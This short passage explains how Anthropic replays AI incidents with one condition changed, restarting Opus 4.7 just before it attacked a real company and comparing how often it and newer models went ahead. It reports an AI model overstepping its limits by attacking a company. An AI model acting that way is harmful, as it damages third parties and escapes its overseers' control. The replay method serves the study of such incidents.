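AI developers can replay an incident with one condition changed, which investigators of a reactor accident such as Chernobyl cannot do. Anthropic could restart Opus 4.7 just before it attacked a real company, add one notice and count how often it went ahead. It could also put newer models in the same position. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 generally backed off more often than the models involved in the incidents, although Opus 5 did worse than the original model in one incident. Anthropic warns that these replays are an unreliable guide to what the newer models would do from the start, because each began with another model's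 actions already on the record and usually ran for only one step.
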